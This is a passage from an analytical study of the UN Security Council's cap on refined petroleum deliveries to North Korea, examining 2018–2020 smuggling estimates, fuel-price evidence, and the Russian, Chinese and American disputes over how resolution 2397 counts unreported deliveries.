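The two statements are compatible if "flouting" means ignoring the rules that come with a cap. Every unreported shipment breaks those rules, even if the year's total stays below 500,000 barrels. The summary also covers crude oil, although the American submissions dealt only with refined products, which suggests that the Panel was using "flouting" loosely. The Panel attributed the claim that North Korea had already obtained more than 500,000 barrels to "one Member State", and noted that another had queried it. Someone who read only the summary would still have got a stronger impression than the Panel's evidence supported.

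The wording had to suit experts from different countries. Seven experts signed the report, including the coordinator, Hugh Griffiths from Britain, as well as Dmitry Kiku from Russia and Jiahu Zong from China. The eighth had started work only four days earlier. Experts could record dissent in footnotes, and two did so elsewhere in the report, noting a lack of evidence about North Korean cash couriers in Iran. The sentence on the cap has no such footnote, so both the American and the Russian expert could probably accept its wording.

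Governments had also disagreed over the Panel's previous report. Haley told the UN Security Council in September that Russia had threatened to block the report's release unless the Panel removed evidence of Russian violations from the open text. She said the Panel had given in. Nebenzia answered that governments were entitled to comment, that a passage about a Russian company had only been moved to a confidential appendix, and that the American expert had signed the revised version. Poland's ambassador said that facts, once established, "should not be negotiated". The United States had blocked publication of the revised version before the meeting.

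A diplomat had told AFP that Russia objected to that earlier report because it said North Korea had exceeded the cap. If the diplomat was right, the Panel backed away from that finding between August and February. Russian pressure or closer checking of the American figures may explain the change. The earlier report may also have only repeated the American claim.

The Panel itself chose the word "definitive", and no rule required evidence that strong. It referred several times to its "evidentiary standards" without defining them, for instance when it rejected documents from the head of a shipping start-up. The UN Security Council once came close to setting standards for all such groups. In *Resolution 1732* (2006), the Council took note "with interest" of a working group's report on best practices and asked its committees to do the same, but it did not make the practices binding. According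 to the High Level Review of United Nations Sanctions' *Compendium*, experts from several UN panels later said they wanted clear, public standards of evidence, partly because governments would then be more willing to share information. Some of them pointed to the working group's report as useful guidance.

The outcome depended on the standard of evidence. At the crude oil conversion rate, the Russian and Chinese declarations that the Panel had for 2018 came to about 316,000 barrels. The *Yuk Tung*'s cargo would have brought the total to about 373,500, which was 126,500 below the cap. In the lowest American scenario, 23 average tanker arrivals would have delivered that much, and the United States had listed 148 by mid-August. If smuggled fuel counted towards the cap, a breach was therefore very likely, wording Britain had also used. But the Panel could not document 23 more cargoes as it had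 documented the *Yuk Tung*'s. It was already investigating more than 50 ships and 160 companies, and cyberattacks were hampering its work.

Later disclosures brought the documented total much closer to the cap. The Committee's website eventually showed 401,054 barrels of declared deliveries for 2018. The total rises to about 506,000 barrels, at the conversion rate for diesel, if it includes the *Yuk Tung*'s cargo, the two *Shang Yuan Bao* shipments that a Taiwanese court described, and the January cargoes that the Treasury attributed to the *Patriot*. That is barely over the cap, and it would be just under if the *Patriot* and the *Shang Yuan Bao* had carried heavy fuel oil. It would also be too high if Russia had already declared the *Patriot*'s fuel, or if the *Yuk Tung*'s cargo went elsewhere. But it leaves out the *Wan Heng 11*'s April cargo and nearly all of the tanker arrivals that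 the Americans had counted.

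## Independent estimates of North Korea's fuel supply

The cargoes that investigators could document for 2018 add up to little more than the cap of 500,000 barrels. The United States reached far higher totals by counting tankers. Some outside researchers estimated North Korea's imports from its fuel consumption, and others tracked fuel prices in its markets. Both kinds of evidence suggest that imports were well above the cap. But the outside estimates of unreported fuel in 2018 mostly draw on the American tanker count, so they provide less independent support for it than they seem to.

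### Working backwards from fuel use

North Korea publishes almost no energy statistics, so von Hippel and Hayes built an energy balance, an account in which the supply of each fuel has to match its use. They work with the Nautilus Institute, a Californian research group. The balance appears in *Updated Estimates of Refined Product Supply and Demand in the DPRK, 2010–2020* (2020), which updates their *Estimates of Refined Product Supply and Demand in the DPRK, 2010–2017* (2019).

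The researchers start from 1990, which they consider the last normal year for North Korea's energy supply, and estimate how fuel use has changed since then in each sector, from trucking and fishing to cement-making and the armed forces. Their evidence includes visitors' reports, estimates of industrial output, and customs records of imported vehicles and generators. They then add the fuel burned to generate electricity and subtract what the country's refineries produce, which leaves the amount that must have been imported.

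For 2018 they estimate that all these sectors used 8,686 terajoules of diesel and that electricity generation used another 6,740. The refineries produced 7,163 terajoules, which leaves 8,263 to be imported. Diesel imports alone would therefore have been nearly 200,000 tons, or about 1.5 million barrels, three times the cap.

The table gives their main results in terajoules. The last row converts the results to barrels using their rough rate of 24 tons per terajoule and the American rate of 7.7 barrels per ton.

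| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gasoline refined in North Korea | 6,025 | 8,610 | 9,612 | 9,586 |
| Gasoline imported | 6,434 | 4,077 | 2,879 | 2,679 |
| Diesel refined in North Korea | 5,859 | 6,468 | 7,163 | 7,163 |
| Diesel imported | 19,004 | 9,778 | 8,263 | 9,432 |
| All refined products imported | 29,634 | 16,543 | 13,027 | 14,127 |
| The same in barrels | 5.5 million | 3.1 million | 2.4 million | 2.6 million |

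On these figures, imports fell by more than half between 2016 and 2018, but they would have had to fall by nine-tenths to reach the cap. The 2016 figure is about a million barrels higher than the American government's 4.5 million. In September 2017, though, Nautilus thought the American total for crude and refined oil together was in line with its own estimates, according to BloombergQuint's *Sanctions to Cut North Korea Fuel Imports as Crude Keeps Flowing* (2017).

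Most of the rise in domestic gasoline production comes from a catalytic cracker, a unit that turns heavy fuel oil into lighter products. Von Hippel and Hayes saw the cracker in satellite images of the refinery near Sinuiju, on the Chinese border. The unit was missing in May 2015 and in place by February 2017. They guessed its capacity from the standard sizes that manufacturers sell.

Nautilus also assumes that China sent 715,000 tons of crude oil through its pipeline in 2018, although China reported only 525,000. The crude is waxy and can block the pipeline if the flow drops too far, especially in winter. Nautilus calculated about 645,000 tons for a normal year from a press report of the minimum flow, then added more because the same report said China had increased supplies that summer. Kim's *Analysis of North Korea's Oil Trade and Policy Implications* (2019), a study for the Korea Development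 Institute (KDI) in South Korea, puts the usual amount at only about 500,000 tons. If China's figure is right, the refineries made roughly 110,000 fewer tons of gasoline, diesel and kerosene than Nautilus estimates, and North Korea had to import that much more to cover the same use.

Fuel use is the least reliable part of the Nautilus estimate. For imports to have stayed within the cap, actual fuel use in 2018, excluding heavy fuel oil, would have to have been about 30 per cent lower than estimated. An error of that size is possible in a country that publishes no figures. The most uncertain figure is probably the amount of gasoline and diesel burned to generate electricity, much of it in small private generators, which equals three-quarters of all the estimated imports. Yet even with no generator use at all, imports would have been about 600,000 barrels, still above the cap.

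### How much of this is independent

Von Hippel and Hayes lowered their estimates of fuel use to reflect the sanctions, but only as far as seemed consistent with visitors' reports of modest shortages. They then assumed that unreported imports met any use that known supplies did not cover, so their estimate of supply depended on their estimate of use.

They estimated the size of those imports in 2018 from the American tanker count, which they credited to the Panel. Extending the 50 per cent scenario to the end of the year gave 260,000 tons, or 2 million barrels, which they treated as an upper limit because some of the port calls might not have been smuggled deliveries. They instead assumed about 160,000 tons, or 1.2 million barrels, slightly less than the lowest American scenario would give for a full year. For 2019 they assumed 165,000 tons.

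Von Hippel and Hayes call the 160,000 tons the total unreported trade, but they also list the same amount as an addition to unofficial Russian exports. The second description fits their balance better. The balance shows total imports of 13,027 terajoules, or about 313,000 tons, and subtracting what Russia and China reported leaves more than 260,000 tons unreported.

Their estimate for 2017 is independent of the American count. It bases unofficial Russian exports on customs transactions that the Asan Institute traced between a Russian oil company and three North Korean businesses. It also assumes another 120,000 tons of diesel, partly because visitors saw few signs of a shortage. That amount roughly matches shipments through a Taiwanese company that the Panel had investigated. If imports were about 3.1 million barrels in 2017, they would have had to fall by five-sixths within a year to meet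 the cap, and a drop that steep should have shown up in fuel prices.

### What a working cap should have done to prices

When supply falls sharply, prices should rise and stay high until more fuel arrives or people find ways to use less. According to the Nautilus figures, diesel should have become particularly scarce if imports had stayed within the cap. In 2018 the refineries could have provided 77 per cent of the 2016 gasoline supply without any imports, but only 29 per cent of the diesel, or 40 per cent if North Korea had used its entire import allowance for diesel.

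Most price data come from Daily NK, a news site run by North Korean defectors who call traders inside the country. *China's Sanctions Enforcement and Fuel Prices in North Korea* (Katzeff Silberstein, 2019) averages Daily NK's prices for three cities. The last row of the table covers only Pyongyang and comes from Daily NK's *Why are fuel prices falling in North Korea*.

| Date of report | Gasoline, won per kilogram | What had just happened |
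|---|---|---|
| Early September 2017 | 14,300 | Sixth nuclear test |
| 13 September 2017 | Over 20,000 | First cap on refined products |
| 18 October 2017 | About 24,000 | Tighter Chinese trade controls |
| 19 June 2018 | Under 6,700 | Kim Jong-un's third visit to China |
| 26 December 2018 | 15,200 | Harvest and onset of winter |
| 30 April 2019 | 8,600 | Falling trade with China |

Gasoline prices in North Korea peaked more than two months before the 500,000-barrel cap took effect. By the time the United States asked for a halt to deliveries, they were lower than in January 2017. Five days into Russia's hold, Reuters' *North Korean fuel prices drop, suggesting UN sanctions being undermined* (2018) reported that gasoline prices had nearly halved since late March.

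Diesel is the better test, and it did not become unusually expensive relative to gasoline. In mid-2013, long before any cap, diesel cost about 65 per cent as much as gasoline per kilogram. In the Reuters figures quoted by von Hippel and Hayes, the ratio was about 46 per cent in March 2018 and 69 per cent in July. In Daily NK's Pyongyang prices, it was 76 per cent in April 2019. If diesel supply had fallen by 60 per cent and gasoline supply by a quarter, the ratio would probably have risen much more.

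Kim (2020), in *Finding Loopholes in Sanctions*, tested the effect of sanctions with an event study of monthly fuel prices from September 2010 to November 2018. Kim estimated what fuel should have cost given the exchange rate, the price of rice, Chinese export prices and recorded imports, then looked for unexplained increases around each round of sanctions. In October 2017 diesel cost 4.3 times the Singapore price, compared with an average of 1.5 times over the period. The unexplained increase in diesel prices had gone by the end of 2017, but the increase in gasoline prices lasted into the first half of 2018.

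The price data are independent of the American tanker count, so this is useful evidence. But Kim had no figures for domestic refining or fuel use and assumed that neither had changed much, even though the new cracker had probably raised gasoline output by about 40 per cent. The model also extends only five months past the last resolution, so it could not detect an effect that began or returned after May 2018.

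The price reports are rough. Asia Press (2019), which has its own contacts inside North Korea, wrote that gasoline passed $2.65 a litre in 2018 and started to fall about half a year later. That is around $3.50 a kilogram, far above the 2018 peak of $2.22 that Reuters found in Daily NK's data, though the two sources agree on the direction of prices. DW's *Russia 'increasing oil exports' to North Korea* says Asia Press contacts had also reported a fall in late 2017, with diesel down 60 per cent from early November and gasoline down 25 per cent.

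Not every price returned to normal. NK News' *Gas prices in Pyongyang continue to fall, NK Pro data shows* found that foreigners in the capital were still paying 55 per cent more for petrol than in April 2017, even after three price cuts in a year. FPRI's *The calm throughout the storm* (2018) described North Korean market prices as remarkably stable up to May 2018, apart from some months of unsteady diesel prices.

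### Other reasons for cheap fuel

Katzeff Silberstein thinks that the army, state bodies and private citizens bought up fuel in 2017 because they expected sanctions. Hoarding would explain why prices peaked so early, and releasing the fuel would have lowered prices in 2018. The Nautilus balance leaves out changes in stocks. For imports to have stayed within the cap, stocks would have had to supply about 1.9 million barrels in 2018, roughly four months of imports at the 2016 rate. North Korea would have had to build up those stocks while imports were already falling, and they would have been running down by April 2019, when prices fell again. The Nautilus Institute's *Estimate of Oil Storage Capacity in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* updates a 1982 survey of the country's tanks, but their capacity does not show how much fuel they held.

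38 North's *Fuel prices are dropping in North Korea, and that's a little odd* suggested that prices might have fallen in 2018 because China sent more crude through the pipeline, which outsiders would hardly notice. This could have broken the separate cap on crude oil without breaking the one on refined products. The explanation works better for gasoline than for diesel. Nautilus estimates that only 23 per cent of the refinery's output is diesel, so replacing the unreported diesel would have taken over half a million extra tons of crude. The Nautilus balance already assumes 190,000 tons more crude than China reported.

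Lower demand is the most serious alternative explanation. Kim notes that the ban on coal exports probably meant fewer trucks running from mines to ports, which would have reduced diesel use in particular. A source in South Pyongan province told Daily NK in 2019 that vehicles were still on the road but were moving fewer goods. Katzeff Silberstein adds that the army gets its fuel first, so market prices also depend on how much it takes. But if the cap held, diesel use would have had to fall by about 60 per cent for fuel prices to stay stable, and visitors did not describe an economic collapse on that scale.

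CSIS's *Pyongyang Gas Stations and Fluctuating Fuel Prices*, which offers limited evidence from satellite images, found no sign of a long suspension of fuel supplies in 2017, although reports at the time, mostly from defectors, had suggested one. Some of the 2017 price spike may therefore have come from fear of a shortage rather than an actual one. This possibility makes the later fall in prices weaker evidence of new deliveries, but it does not explain how diesel stayed affordable for more than a year under the cap.

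### Outside estimates that reuse the tanker count

In December 2018, Go, the Asan Institute researcher, estimated that ship-to-ship transfers had brought in 236,818 to 355,228 tons that year (1.8 to 2.7 million barrels), Daily NK later reported. The Los Angeles Times (2019) cited a similar claim by Go, that smuggling was supplying half to two-thirds as much oil as North Korea had received before the 2017 sanctions.

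The seemingly precise figures can be reproduced almost to the ton from the American table from July. Doubling that table's total of 197,349 deadweight tons and assuming that the tankers were 60 per cent full gives the lower figure, and assuming 90 per cent gives the upper one. Go may have reached these numbers some other way, but it is very unlikely that both match by coincidence.

In the 2020 paper, Go explicitly extrapolated from the American count. A North Korean tanker had called at port every 1.55 days on average, and Go assumed that this pace continued to the end of the year with tanks 70 per cent full. This gave an estimate of 7,410 barrels a day, or 2.7 million for 2018. Go acknowledged that the trend was steady partly because the calculation used each ship's listed capacity, since nobody had measured the cargoes.

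Kim applied a similar method to the September count of 148 deliveries, using the three American load factors, and added reported deliveries to reach a total of 200,000 to 450,000 tons for 2018. Daily NK puts the reported deliveries at 47,872 tons, about 6,400 more than the Panel had in early 2019. The later tonnage also largely explains the Committee's total of 401,054 barrels, since it implies a plausible 8.4 barrels per ton.

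A separate count of the 2018 tanker arrivals would have been a better check, but Byrne and colleagues used images of Nampo from 2020.

### The 2018 estimates side by side

The table converts tons at 7.7 barrels per ton, the American rate.

| Estimate for 2018 | Million barrels | What it covers | Independent of the American count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American scenarios, July | 0.5 to 1.4 | Unreported fuel, January to May | No, this is the count |
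| von Hippel and Hayes, assumed unreported trade | 1.2, upper limit 2.0 | Unreported fuel, full year | No |
| von Hippel and Hayes, energy balance | 2.4 | All refined imports, full year | Partly |
| Go, December 2018 | 1.8 to 2.7 | Unreported fuel, full year | Apparently not |
| Go, 2020 | 2.7 | Unreported fuel, full year | No |
| Kim, volume estimate | 1.5 to 3.5 | All refined imports, full year | No |
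| Market prices | No volume | Scarcity of gasoline and diesel | Yes |

Every full-year estimate is more than twice the cap. The estimates agree largely because they use the same list of tankers, so if most of those port calls were not deliveries, nearly all of them would be too high. The 2017 import estimate and the price of diesel don't depend on the list. Together they make it very likely that North Korea imported more than 500,000 barrels in 2018, since otherwise it would have lost more than half its diesel with little lasting effect on the price. But they are not precise enough to establish whether it imported one million barrels or three million.

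## Whether unreported deliveries counted, and who could declare a breach

If smuggled fuel counted towards the cap, North Korea had very probably exceeded it by the summer of 2018. Russia argued on 30 July that there were still no grounds to stop deliveries, because the amounts governments had reported were far below the 500,000-barrel cap. On that view, the amount of fuel smuggled did not matter. Both sides relied on paragraph 5 of resolution 2397, which the Council had drafted loosely enough to give each some support.

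### The arguments step by step

Neither government published a full legal argument. The American one is in the submission of 17 September 2018, which leaves some of the steps implied:

1. The Council set its thresholds for all fuel "sold, supplied, or transferred" to North Korea, whether or not a government reports it.
2. A smuggler who pumps fuel into a North Korean tanker transfers it to North Korea.
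3. On any reasonable estimate, these transfers came to more than 500,000 barrels.
4. The Committee must therefore halt all deliveries.

Russia set out its position most fully in a letter of 27 July 2020, which the UN Panel of Experts (2020) printed in its midterm report:

1. States must stop deliveries when they receive notice that the total has reached 95 per cent of the cap.
2. The total consists of what suppliers have reported.
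3. That total was below the threshold, and nobody had sent a notice.
4. Until a notice arrives, exports of refined petroleum comply with the sanctions.

Russia left the second step out of its 2020 letter, but its July 2018 note depends on that step. In a letter dated the same day as Russia's 2020 letter, China asked for better evidence and objected to the conversion of tons into barrels. Unlike Russia, it did not argue that exports remained lawful until a notice arrived.

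### Which barrels use up the allowance

The wording of the thresholds favours the United States' view that unreported deliveries counted. In paragraph 5 the UN Security Council used "notifies" for suppliers' reports, so it could easily have tied the thresholds to notified amounts, but it wrote "sold, supplied, or transferred". In paragraph 9 it described North Korea as obtaining petroleum "illegally through ship-to-ship transfers", so it evidently regarded smuggling as a kind of transfer. The exemption also covers "procurement by the DPRK" (North Korea), and a buyer's procurement would normally include anything it bought from smugglers.

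Russia can point to the public table on the Committee's website. The Council used the same phrase for the table's total, which comes from governments' reports, and the phrase presumably has the same meaning throughout the sentence. A smuggled cargo often has no known source country, so it would not fit in such a table.

A more basic difficulty is that the exemption can be read in two ways. It could exempt the first 500,000 barrels to reach North Korea if they meet the three conditions, in which case smuggled barrels count toward the 500,000. It could also exempt up to 500,000 barrels of fuel that meets the conditions, in which case smuggled fuel does not count because it never meets them.

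If smugglers bring in 400,000 barrels by the end of April and governments report another 60,000, the United States would count all 460,000. The Secretary should then already have sent two warnings, and lawful suppliers could deliver only 15,000 more barrels before they had to stop. Russia would count only the reported barrels, which are 12 per cent of the cap, so no warning would be due.

The United States' summary of the rule did not help its case. American officials wrote, in a submission the UN Security Council later published, that paragraph 5 limits imports to 500,000 barrels a year "if those transfers are" fully reported and meet the other two conditions. Read literally, this describes an allowance for reported fuel, which is close to Russia's view. The officials then compared that allowance with fuel that nobody had reported.

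The Panel was no more consistent about which deliveries counted. One paragraph of its 2020 midterm report discussed whether "notified shipments have reached the aggregate ceiling", which is the Russian measure. The next paragraph cited an estimate by 43 governments that smuggled deliveries alone had exceeded the same ceiling.

The Russian count is at least as defensible as the American one on the wording of paragraph 5, and it is much easier to apply. The American count fits the purpose of the cap better. The Council wanted to reduce the fuel reaching North Korea, and a limit that ignores smuggled fuel cannot do that if smuggling is the main source. In a July 2020 letter, the United States referred to the Committee's duty to keep "an accurate accounting of the DPRK's actual refined product imports". Paragraph 5 doesn't use the word "actual", but it is hard to see why the Council would care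 only about reported deliveries.

Under the American count, however, smugglers could use up the allowance and so end the lawful trade for the year. If smuggling alone passed the cap every spring, as the American figures suggested it had in 2018, Russia and China could sell refined products to North Korea only in the first few months of each year. They would then have to stop selling the only fuel that anyone had declared to be for ordinary people's livelihoods.

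Russia did not apply its own count consistently either. In September 2018 it demanded a full Panel investigation, which would have been pointless if unreported fuel could never count. In early 2020, according to the UN Panel of Experts, Russia and China responded to the American figures for 2019 by asking for "more conclusive evidence to make a judgment". Both requests imply that good enough evidence of smuggling could establish a breach.

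### Whether exports were lawful without a notice

Russia's other claim, that exports stay lawful until a notice arrives, is harder to defend than its way of counting. The exemption covers up to 500,000 barrels, and the general ban applies to anything beyond that, whether or not the Secretary has sent a notice. The Council also called on all states to check the website regularly "to comply with the annual limits", which would make little sense if they could keep exporting until notified.

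The 95 per cent notice changes the law only between 475,000 and 500,000 barrels, where it obliges suppliers to stop even though the exemption would still cover their deliveries. Outside that range, the absence of a notice does not affect whether a delivery is legal. If only reported fuel counted, the Russian and Chinese exports of 2018 were lawful because the total was below the cap. If smuggled fuel also counted and the total had passed 500,000 barrels, later exports were illegal even without a notice, although an exporter could fairly say that nobody with authority had told it they were.

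Talmon and Dickmann-Peña accept the Russian position on this point, though they accuse Russia of exploiting it. They conclude that states had no duty to seize even smugglers' tankers until a notice went out.

The rule bans all deliveries of refined petroleum unless the supplier qualifies for an exemption. The Panel therefore concluded in 2020 that "only shipments notified in compliance with paragraph 5 are permitted", however much of the allowance remained. It added that tankers making unreported deliveries were liable to seizure.

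Two of the Panel's experts objected in a footnote that the sentence about notified shipments was an "unnecessary broadening of interpretation". They gave no reasons there, but the Panel's reading has a weakness. Suppliers report every thirty days, usually after the fuel has arrived, so the legality of a delivery would depend on a report made weeks later. A strict version of the rule would also make Russian and Chinese deliveries illegal whenever the two governments reported them late. The two experts may have thought that failing to report a delivery breaches the supplier's reporting duty but does not make the delivery itself illegal.

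Even if they were right, most of the smuggling would still be illegal. The exemption does not cover deals involving people who help North Korea evade sanctions, which rules out almost anyone who sells fuel to a disguised tanker at night. The separate ban on ship-to-ship transfers also has no exemption for the first 500,000 barrels. The United States relied on both this ban and the cap in its submission.

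The Committee's conduct also contradicts Talmon and Dickmann-Peña. When it sanctioned 27 vessels in March 2018, mainly for ship-to-ship transfers of petroleum, reported deliveries were far below the first threshold. Russia and China could have blocked the listings but did not, so they evidently agreed that the transfers were violations even without a notice.

### Who could declare a breach

The Secretary's threshold notices don't require a vote by the members. But in its July 2020 letter, Russia wrote that "the Committee notifies all Member States". This may just be loose drafting, but it matters because Russia could stop a notice from the Committee, whereas it has no comparable right to stop the Secretary from carrying out a Council instruction.

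In practice the Secretary could do little without the members, because the Secretary has no investigators and the Council did not explain how to estimate fuel that no government reports. But the Secretary could have used a Panel estimate if the Panel had been willing to make one, and in paragraph 5 the Council also asked the Secretary-General to provide extra resources for the Panel's monitoring. Both points weaken the argument that the notices must depend on the reports the Secretary receives, since the Council would not have imposed a duty that nobody can carry out.

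The United States took its case to the Committee. Under paragraph 19 of resolution 2397, the Committee's mandate to take "appropriate action" on alleged violations also covers the cap. This probably allows the Committee to find that North Korea has exceeded the cap, but does not oblige it to do so, since members can disagree about what is "appropriate". The American claim that the Committee "must urgently act" was a political demand with some legal support.

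The Committee's power to order a halt on its own authority is less clear. Paragraph 5 provides for a halt only when the total reaches 95 per cent, at which point the Secretary must tell states to stop whether or not the Committee orders it. Before then, a Committee order would take away an exemption that the full Council had granted. The Committee could have helped most by settling the total, because the order would then have followed from the resolution.

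### The standard of proof

The Council knew how to set a standard of proof, because it did so several times in the same resolution.

| Paragraph of resolution 2397 | Measure | Who decides | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Warn suppliers, then tell them to stop | Committee Secretary | None stated |
| 9 | Seize and impound a ship | The state whose port or waters it is in | "Reasonable grounds to believe" |
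| 10 | Ask other states for shipping records | Any state | "Information to suspect" |
| 11 | Deny a ship insurance | The insurer's state | "Reasonable grounds to believe" |
| 12 | Remove a ship from the register | The flag state | "Reasonable grounds to believe" |

The Council may have left paragraph 5 without a standard of proof because it expected the Secretary to add up governments' reports, which doesn't require weighing evidence. This explanation supports the Russian count. If smuggled fuel counts, somebody has to choose a standard, and "reasonable grounds" is the obvious one to borrow. The American case in July 2018 would have met that standard, at least with the reported deliveries added.

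Russia and China wanted much more evidence. China wrote in 2020 that the Committee should act only on "solid evidence and sufficient facts". It complained that the 43 governments had not given an accurate amount for each shipment, and called it "neither scientific nor prudent" to conclude from estimates that the cap had been breached. A year earlier its foreign ministry had said the matter needed "solid and credible facts" and "abundant discussion and study", as Dhaka Tribune reported.

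This is reasonable as a general principle, but requiring the amount in every shipment to be known is not. Smugglers hide that information, so under China's standard, the better North Korea hid its imports, the safer it would be from a finding that it had imported too much. The exact amounts are also unnecessary, because a total must be above a limit if the lowest plausible estimate is. The United States complained in its 2020 letter that Russia and China were "offering no alternative for how to reflect these volumes". This was fair, although Russia had at least proposed a Panel investigation two years earlier.

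A higher standard of proof makes sense when a mistake would do serious harm. A halt ordered in July 2018 would have expired on 31 December, so if it was mistaken, Russia and China would have lost less than half a year of fairly small sales. North Koreans who depended on the fuel would have suffered more, but a mistaken refusal to halt deliveries also did harm, by weakening a limit meant to restrain a nuclear programme. Since the harm was modest either way, it would have been sensible to ask whether a breach was more likely than not. The United States had the better case by that test if smuggled fuel counted.

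No rule specified who had to prove what. Any member can place a hold without giving evidence, so in practice a government making a proposal has to satisfy the most sceptical member. Under the rules the UN Security Council published for its Haiti committee in 2023, a member that places a hold can have the committee request information from the states concerned or the experts.

### What the hold protected

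The hold did not make any delivery legal. Since smuggling was already banned, it protected only the reported sales by Russia and China.

Those sales were small. According to the tonnages the Panel had in early 2019, the two countries delivered about 22,700 tons in the second half of 2018, or about 29,100 tons if all the fuel they reported later also belonged to those months. That is between 175,000 and 224,000 barrels at the American conversion rate. A halt on 19 July would have come too late to stop some of July's deliveries. North Korea's total imports in 2018 were perhaps 2.4 million barrels, according to the Nautilus energy balance, so the halt would have removed less than a tenth of a year's supply.

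A halt might also have made the smuggling ban easier to enforce. While some deliveries were lawful, an official who saw a tanker heading for Nampo had to find out whether a government had reported the cargo or was about to. After a halt, any refined fuel going to North Korea for the rest of the year would have been illegal, which would also have given shipping companies and insurers a simpler rule to follow. The United States did not make this argument in its September submission, although easier enforcement was probably a better reason for a halt than the amount of fuel involved.

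### Why Russia and China objected

Some of the doubt about the evidence was probably genuine, since the Panel and several other Council members did not endorse the American total either. But doubt cannot explain Russia's claim that only reported fuel counted. Russia's later conduct also does not suggest much commitment to independent investigation. In 2024, the day after a Russian veto closed the Panel, the White House said that Russia itself had been shipping fuel to North Korea in amounts that appeared to exceed the cap, according to Reuters' *U.S. White House* (2024). This is weak evidence of what Russia wanted in 2018, because its relations with both Washington and Pyongyang had changed a great deal by 2024.

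Russia and China had little money at stake, although The Diplomat's *Russia China block UN from saying North Korea violated sanctions* (2019) describes them as key suppliers of petroleum products to North Korea, which suggests a commercial motive. At the $99 a barrel that the *Yuk Tung*'s cargo fetched, the sales at risk were worth about $17 million to $22 million, and probably less, because much of what China sold was cheap heavy product. The order would not have affected China's much larger crude oil deliveries. Russia and China also held to their position in 2020, when they were selling much less refined fuel.

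Russia's interest in a railway to South Korea, which Haley suggested as a motive for blocking the fuel declaration, does not explain much. The Council had already exempted Russian coal exports through the North Korean port of Rajin in paragraph 16 of resolution 2397, and blocking the declaration would have advanced a longer line only by helping to keep relations with Pyongyang friendly.

Diplomacy better explains Russia and China's objections in the summer of 2018. Nebenzia told the UN Security Council that "sanctions cannot replace diplomacy" and that one side could not make demands while offering nothing in return. He cited the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal that May as a reason for North Korea to distrust Washington's promises. But Russia and China raised the same objections in July 2020, after North Korea had, by the Panel's count, launched at least eight short-range missiles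 in a single month. If they had only been protecting the 2018 talks, they would probably have become more flexible by then.

Russia and China were probably more worried about the precedent than the order itself. If the Committee had agreed that smuggled fuel counted, the United States could have presented a new tanker count each spring, and the Secretary would have had to act on the total without asking the members. Russia and China would then have lost control over when their own exports had to stop, largely because of American intelligence they could not check. Nebenzia complained that Washington was beginning to confuse the UN Security Council with its own National Security Council.

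This would also explain why they accepted intelligence from other governments when the Committee listed ships, since they could judge each ship separately and block any listing they disliked. Russia's objection to the Panel's midterm report of August 2018, as DW described it, fits as well, because the report would have put a UN body on record as counting smuggled fuel, even though it could not have stopped any deliveries. Côte d'Ivoire's ambassador lent some support to DW's account by linking the "main blocking factor" to the dispute over how to calculate imports.

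## Repeated requests after 2018 and deliveries since the Panel ended

Russia and China blocked the 2018 request while talks with North Korea were under way, and said the American evidence was insufficient. By 2020 they were also objecting that the Committee had no rate for converting tons into barrels. The talks later collapsed, the United States came back with more images and dozens of co-sponsors, and the Committee settled the conversion rates. Yet the Committee has apparently never declared that North Korea exceeded the cap, which suggests that neither the talks nor these objections were the main obstacle.

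### June 2019: adding the declared fuel

The United States tried again on 11 June 2019, joined by 25 other governments. According to Associated Press' *US and 25 nations accuse North Korea of violating sanctions* (2019), they asked the Committee to rule that North Korea had breached the cap and to demand an immediate halt to deliveries. CBS News reported that France signed the letter. In the Council debate of September 2018, France had condemned the smuggling without saying that North Korea had exceeded the cap.

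The Panel described the evidence in its midterm report, which the UN Security Council published in August. The sponsors had counted 70 deliveries between 1 January and 23 April, or one every 1.6 days, about the same pace as in early 2018. The tankers would have delivered 1.093 million barrels if full, or about 405,000 if loaded to a third of deadweight, which is below the 500,000-barrel cap. This time the sponsors also added the deliveries declared by Russia and China, as the United States could have done in 2018. The two countries had reported 23,169 tons by April, or about 178,000 barrels at the American conversion rate. Adding these raises the lowest estimate to about 583,000 barrels, which is above the cap.

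The 2019 case was stronger than the one made in July 2018. If each tanker had delivered only a third of a full cargo, rather than a third of its deadweight, the 2018 total would have been below the cap, but the 2019 total would still have been above it, at about 543,000 barrels.

The Panel's report also justified the choice of a third on the grounds that a smaller cargo would probably not be worth a tanker's voyage. That is plausible, but the one cargo with a documented quantity was slightly smaller than the lowest scenario's average delivery of about 5,800 barrels. That cargo was aboard the Vietnamese-flagged *Viet Tin 01*, which unloaded at Nampo on 26 February 2019 with papers naming the South Korean port of Ulsan as its destination. Singapore, its last recorded port of call, told the Panel that the ship had been carrying 5,108 barrels. The ship had loitered off Taiwan for several days,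 so it may have sold or taken on fuel there.

The *Viet Tin 01* was one of several foreign tankers that had begun to sail directly to North Korea. Another, the *Sen Lin 01*, called at Nampo ten times in four months. A third, the *New Regent*, had supplied North Korean tankers at sea until the Committee barred it from ports in 2018. A government told the Panel that the ban had probably led North Korea to use the ship for direct deliveries instead.

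Russia and China replied on 18 June, the last day for objections. Russia called a decision "premature" and wrote that it was "still considering" the American information, including "the results of the computer modelling". China wanted more evidence. The passages the Panel quoted from the two replies contained no competing estimate. The Diplomat reported that the two governments had blocked the request.

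### July 2020: fewer deliveries by larger ships

On 24 July 2020, 43 governments sent the Committee another request, which the UN Security Council published with the Panel's next midterm report. They had counted 56 deliveries between 1 January and 30 May, compared with 89 in the same months of 2018. But the volume was larger, at nearly 600,000 barrels if the tankers were a third full, over 900,000 if they were half full and over 1.6 million if they were 90 per cent full. That works out to an average deadweight of about 4,000 tons per tanker, about 80 per cent more than in the 2018 table.

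The Panel attributed the difference to the growing use of large foreign tankers. The biggest, the *Diamond 8*, called at Nampo at least twice that spring. Its listed deadweight was about eight times that of the *Saebyol*, one of the busiest North Korean tankers. Direct deliveries also made the count more reliable, because a foreign tanker unloading at Nampo is unlikely to be moving North Korean fuel along the coast, and investigators can show that it is a supplier without photographing it alongside another ship.

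Talmon and Dickmann-Peña write that the range of 600,000 to 1.6 million barrels includes the declared deliveries, whereas the Panel presents it as smuggled fuel alone. The Panel is probably right, because the three volumes rise almost exactly in proportion to the three load factors. They would not if each included the same 106,000 barrels of declared fuel. The sponsors could therefore claim a breach in every scenario without counting any deliveries that Russia or China had reported.

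They had converted the declared tonnage at about 7.98 barrels per ton, the rate that Byrne and colleagues say the Council agreed on a few months later.

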